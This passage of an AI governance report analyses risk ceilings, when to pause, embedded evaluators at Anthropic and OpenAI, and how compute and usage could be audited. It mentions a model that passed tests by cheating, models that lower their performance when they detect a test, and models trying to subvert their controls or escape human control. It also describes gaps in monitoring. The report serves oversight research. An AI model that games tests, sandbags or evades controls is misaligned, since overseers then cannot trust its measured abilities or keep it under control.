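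Whether the ceiling then does more harm than good depends on what is held fixed in the comparison. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% regardless of how well safety research works, the ceiling at half productivity raises it by 7 points. If instead the models are as dangerous as before and only the research is weaker, the risk at full speed is 94%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88% with a delay of 33 months. Developers miss the deadline by a wide margin in both cases.

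If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors raise the risk by 5 points and the waiting period raises it by 17, because both keep dangerous models in operation for longer. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 5 points, because developers accumulate chips while their models are weak and then pass more quickly through the dangerous levels.

This reverses the usual worry about an overhang of unused chips, and it assumes that a step is equally dangerous however fast developers take it. If hurried steps are more dangerous, as seems likely when a company has no time to examine each model, the pause could increase the risk.

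### When a month of delay is worth most

A month of delay has a benefit and a cost. Developers learn more about safety, which reduces all the danger still to come, but the model they already have stays in operation for another month. Gan writes the value of a month as

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still.

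At the start of the risky period, *m* is 0.086 with the usual safety effort, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a one-month pause removes 0.117 of hazard. Later pauses remove less, because less danger remains to protect against and the current model is more dangerous. After about 16 months, a pause adds to the hazard. A developer that waits until its models are nearly at their most dangerous gains nothing from a pause unless it can withdraw them from use.

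If knowledge keeps its value, the best time for a 12-month pause is therefore the very beginning. Such a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, provided the compute used for capabilities goes to safety research during the pause and development then follows its original path. This appears to contradict the AI Futures Project, which most wants to slow down late because stronger AI can do better safety research.

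Gan tests that argument. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If instead half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time moves to the third month, but the gain is negligible. If both are true, the best time is just after month 9, but pausing then rather than immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

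A ceiling on monthly risk can rule out the best time to pause. Suppose both assumptions hold and the ceiling is 0.15 per month, about three times as high as in the main scenario. A 12-month pause keeps the industry below the ceiling only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. During an earlier pause, developers learn too little that still applies to the final models, and a later one begins after the hazard has already passed the ceiling. The best permitted pause reduces risk by 43 points, compared with 48 when there is no ceiling.

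### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75%, the 40% and the 12-month deadline all come from an example that the AI Futures Project offered only as an illustration, and none of them was measured. As in the paper on safety compute, Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the 40%. The ceiling needs at least 0.57 of that assumed productivity, but the assumption is a guess and the actual productivity is unknown. To use the result, a government would have to find out how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and how much of that protection carries over to stronger models.

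Gan also assumes that developers follow the rule, that assessors can observe the hazard, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If the risky period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, keeping both promises is somewhat easier. The minimum productivity falls to 0.50, and the 12-month learning schedule needs 0.59. But under that schedule customers lose 43% of five-year value, because they get nothing for four of the five years.

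Many people think that a full-speed risk of 75% is far too high. Gan repeats the analysis with 25%, 10% and 5%, and the two thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69. This offers only limited reassurance, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk, to about 0.34%, 0.12% and 0.06% per company per month, and developers have to reduce the smaller danger by the same factor.

A law would more likely set one ceiling and keep it. Gan does not study that case, but the formulas can be applied to it. With a ceiling of 1.6% per company and a full-speed risk of 10%, the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to about 0.21, so the government could keep both promises even if safety research were fairly unproductive. With a full-speed risk of 5%, the hazard for the whole industry peaks at about 4.4% per month, below the combined ceiling of 4.9%. Assessors who put the full-speed risk at 5% would therefore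 never find a violation, and the rule would not slow any company down.

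## How an outside party could check compliance

A ceiling on risk would need assessors who can see what a developer's own staff see. Anthropic has had a team of this kind since October 2026. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff from METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between outsiders' understanding of its systems and its own.

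CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but it will try to share details when the stakes justify it. Other METR researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

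Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These terms followed hard bargaining, and Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

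The embedded team does not appear to have published any findings yet. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from an older project, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes as separate (ETV Bharat). That project still shows how inside access can change an estimate. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 times because it could include models that nobody outside the company had seen, according to Infobae.

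It also shows how redactions limit what readers can check. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers cannot check how it got from that evidence to its conclusions. McCandlish accepts this and still thinks the redactions were right. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's, particularly because METR has been willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

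### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, but the terms differ a lot between assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
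|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later probably its monitoring system | One training run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
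| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

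Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He is right, because assessors who can speak only to approved staff, about one training run, have less access than an employee. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, whose requirements are weaker than the pledge.

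In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the research institute GovAI recommends that assessors stay continuously, report in detail at least every quarter, and have an agreed way to raise urgent concerns. A six-week visit falls well short of this. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the Code does not define "appropriate" and that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

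### What there is to check

The rules in the earlier sections would require a regulator to check six different things. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What to check | Evidence | Who could inspect it | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Chip records, training logs, electricity use | Government inspectors, auditors or the cloud provider | Missing work split into several runs, or spent on synthetic data |
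| Division of compute between uses | Job schedules and customers' bills | Auditors inside the company | Counting research as service to customers |
| Which model assists research | Training dates and records of internal use | Auditors inside the company | Overlooking research filed under another name |
| A model's capability | Tests of released and unreleased models | Specialists with direct access to the models | Scoring a model too high or too low because it cheats or holds back |
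| Whether research is about safety | Research plans, code and results | Researchers in the same field | Accepting capability research under a safety label |
| Level of risk | All of the above, plus security and the conduct of staff | Several independent teams | Reporting a precise number with little behind it |

### Counting the operations in a training run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are detectable. A government can deny someone chips, which it can't do with an idea that has already spread. Chips and operations can be counted. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a government could keep a register of where the chips go. The paper also warns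 that such monitoring could invade privacy and concentrate power, and advises against regulating small-scale computing.

A register shows who has the chips, but not what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit addressed this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model by DeepMind. The scheme has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
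2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. An inspector can repeat parts of the run and see whether the results match.
3. Authorities track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can gather a large number of them in secret.

The inspector does not have to examine every chip. If a hidden run uses *m* of a developer's *N* chips and the inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one that took part is about

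1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*n*.

Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, enough in the earlier example to reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. An inspector needs to examine 114 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that was used. If the secret run uses 300 chips, the inspector needs to examine about 3,800. These figures assume that every chip in the run saved at least one record and that nobody altered those records. Monitoring therefore works well against large runs, but takes more work as better algorithms make small runs dangerous.

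Today's chips do not keep the records Shavit describes, and the method for proving a training run still needs research. AI Futures Project mentions two alternatives that rely mostly on software. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Nvidia already sells AI chips with trusted execution environments, but a signed statement from one chip doesn't show what unreported chips were doing. Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computing than the calculations they verify, which makes them impractical for a frontier training run.

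An American regulator could at first rely on records that developers already have. Developers keep detailed logs because their engineers need them to find faults, and an auditor inside the company could compare the logs with the number of chips and the electricity bill. A developer would need many people to fake all three consistently.

### Following the compute and the models inside a company

The total number of chips also helps an auditor check how a company divides its compute, because the reported uses have to add up to that total. Suppose the developer with 500,000 chips reports that 350,000 of them serve customers, which would satisfy a 70% floor. If customers' bills account for only as much work as 200,000 chips can do, the company has to explain what the other 150,000 are doing. It might be running its service inefficiently, so the auditor would have to know how fast the chips could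 work. The auditor would also have to trace the largest customers, in case one of them is selling training data back to the company.

AI Futures Project suggests network taps, devices that measure the traffic between chips, as a more direct check. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while serving customers requires less communication between chips, so the traffic helps inspectors tell the two apart. A poorly designed tap could expose customers' conversations.

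To check compliance with a waiting period, an auditor needs the date each model finished training and a record of who used it for what. The dates are not hard to get, since METR learned the months in which three unreleased Anthropic models were completed during its 11-week investigation. The usage records are harder to check because of their volume. AI Futures Project proposes having AI systems read them, since the company can wipe a system's memory afterwards so that no secrets leak.

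Investigators have already tried something similar, with mixed results. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Checking for a banned use is simpler than reconstructing an attack, and an auditor has more than six days. But people would still need to check samples of the AI's reports.

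### When a capability score depends on how cheating counts

METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain a capability score can be. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes passed tests by cheating. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. A third way of scoring them gives 71 hours.

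If horizons double every four months, the highest and lowest figures differ by about 18 months of progress. A law that required extra safeguards above a 24-hour horizon would apply to Sol under two of the three methods. METR considers its tests unreliable above about 16 hours because they contain too few long tasks, so the two higher figures are largely extrapolations.

None of the methods is obviously correct. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding the flaw it exploited may take skill that could also help it break into a computer system. A cautious regulator could count cheating as success, which would also reward developers for training their models not to cheat. But the regulator might then impose heavy restrictions on a model that is merely dishonest.

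Models may also perform below their ability in tests, either because the developer trained them to or because they detect the test and lower their performance. A test score therefore shows the least a model can do. AI Futures Project suggests addressing this by fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks, but that requires more access than customers have.

Measuring speed is harder still, because it combines the errors of two measurements. Suppose a law allows a gain of 3 points per quarter on some capability index, and each score may be off by 2 points in either direction. A true gain of 3 points could then be measured as anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. If the law allowed 12 points a year, a true gain of 12 would be measured as between 8 and 16. That error is much smaller relative to the limit, but a developer could break the limit for months before anyone noticed.

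A regulator also needs a baseline rate of progress. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make Anthropic's recent acceleration look larger than it is. It added that the index could also exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. So limits on the pace of capability development, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would need a wide margin for error.

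### Judging purpose and risk

Classifying research as safety work takes expert judgment about why someone did it and what else it could be used for. Requiring companies to publish the work and consulting the researchers who would benefit from the results would both make this easier. A company could easily mislead an auditor who reads only a project's title and plan.

Estimating the total risk requires even more judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If a model scores well on an alignment test, its training may only have taught it to pass that test.

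Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific claims, which would make the task manageable. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. One clear case would disprove the claim, but a sample with no cases would only limit how common they could be. If Apollo found no attempt in 3,000 randomly chosen sessions, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 sessions contained one, assuming that the checkers recognised every attempt they saw. At a company with a million sessions a day, that would still allow attempts in up to about 1,000 sessions daily.

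Such results are useful for deciding which safeguards need work, but they do not provide the monthly probability of catastrophe that a risk ceiling requires.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR's staff are there at the company's invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangement.

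Donors fund METR, and it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies do give it free access to their models. Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no shares in it and not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an organisation that studies frontier models can do little without the companies' cooperation, so an evaluator may fear losing access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report. Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's findings, which reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

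Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less independent. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea. Its work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should not treat it as an audit.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested the effect of changing auditors' incentives in another field, industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories got an auditor chosen at random and paid from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

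A government could copy most of the Gujarat audit scheme for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would be difficult, since few organisations have the skills to do the audits. In Gujarat, a second inspector could recheck an audit by measuring the same chimney. Rechecking an assessment of a model's risk would be harder, because two honest teams can disagree about it. Rechecking would work better for chip counts and usage logs.

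Auditors also need someone to act on their findings. California sued OpenAI in the week of its November announcement, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify, which no embedded evaluator can do now.

### What employees could report

Employees can reveal violations that never appear in a log. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties are harsh enough, protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff might suffice to check how a company divides its compute, though it would still prefer auditors.

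The chance that an employee will report a violation depends on how many people know about it. If 50 employees know that a company is secretly using customers' chips for research, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50 = 92%. If only five know, it is 23%. Moving many thousands of chips would probably involve dozens of engineers, while choosing an easy version of a safety test might involve three. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which is doubtful when they own shares in the company and all fear the same managers.

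California's law protects whistleblowers who report a serious danger or a violation, but not an engineer whose only concern is that the company is going too fast. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act lack such protections.

Embedded evaluators could give staff someone to talk to. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, according to CNA. OpenAI's terms with Apollo make private conversations harder, because if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Someone who wanted to report a manager would be unlikely to go to them. Apollo also cannot publish a claim that rests only on an employee's word unless OpenAI confirms it, so a whistleblower would do better to approach a state official.

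### Why checks between countries need more

A government investigating a domestic company can seize its records, question its staff and punish anyone who lies. It can do none of this in another country, where the government may be helping to hide a violation and employees may have no safe way to report it.

States can cheat in ways that companies rarely could. They can open and alter chips, interfere with the supply of monitoring equipment, or build secret data centres. AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement "dark compute". Satellites could probably find a site with 500,000 such chips. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, the site would need 750 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. A site with 10,000 chips would need only 15 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

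The two sides would also have to trust the equipment. Chinese officials would worry that a monitor built into an American chip was sending secrets to the United States, and American officials would have the same worry about Chinese chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore recommends combining six largely independent methods, so that if one fails or one side distrusts it, the others can still be used. One method uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

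AI Futures Project hopes engineers can adapt existing data centres so the centres can serve customers but not train new models. It thinks that without this preparation, countries wanting a quick agreement might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a time. The countries would also have to agree on inspectors, which is much harder than having one government appoint them.

### What a government could enforce now

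The US government could enforce several of these rules on American developers today if it had the necessary legal powers. The easiest new rule to enforce would be a pause in which developers use all their compute to serve customers, because any new training of a frontier model would be a violation. Auditors could also enforce a cap on large training runs, although they would miss some work split into smaller runs. California can already check whether companies have published the documents its law requires.

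A waiting period is nearly as practical if it forbids all internal use of a new model except for a few listed purposes. With broader exemptions, auditors would need a few months of practice deciding what counts as AI research. They would need a similar trial period for a 70% floor for customers. A government could introduce a 5% floor for safety research at the same time, but it should not raise that floor to 25% until auditors can tell what the 5% floor produces.

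Conditional rules are only partly enforceable. An embedded evaluator can check whether a company ran its tests and stopped when a model crossed the company's own threshold, but whether that threshold was low enough is a matter of opinion. A legal limit on capability would lead to the same disputes as Sol's scores, unless the government set it so far from today's models that every scoring method would place them on the same side of it.

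Nobody can yet enforce a monthly limit on catastrophic risk or a minimum level of safety for a frontier model. Giving assessors more access might narrow their disagreements, but a court asked to fine a company would have no accepted way to decide which assessor was right.
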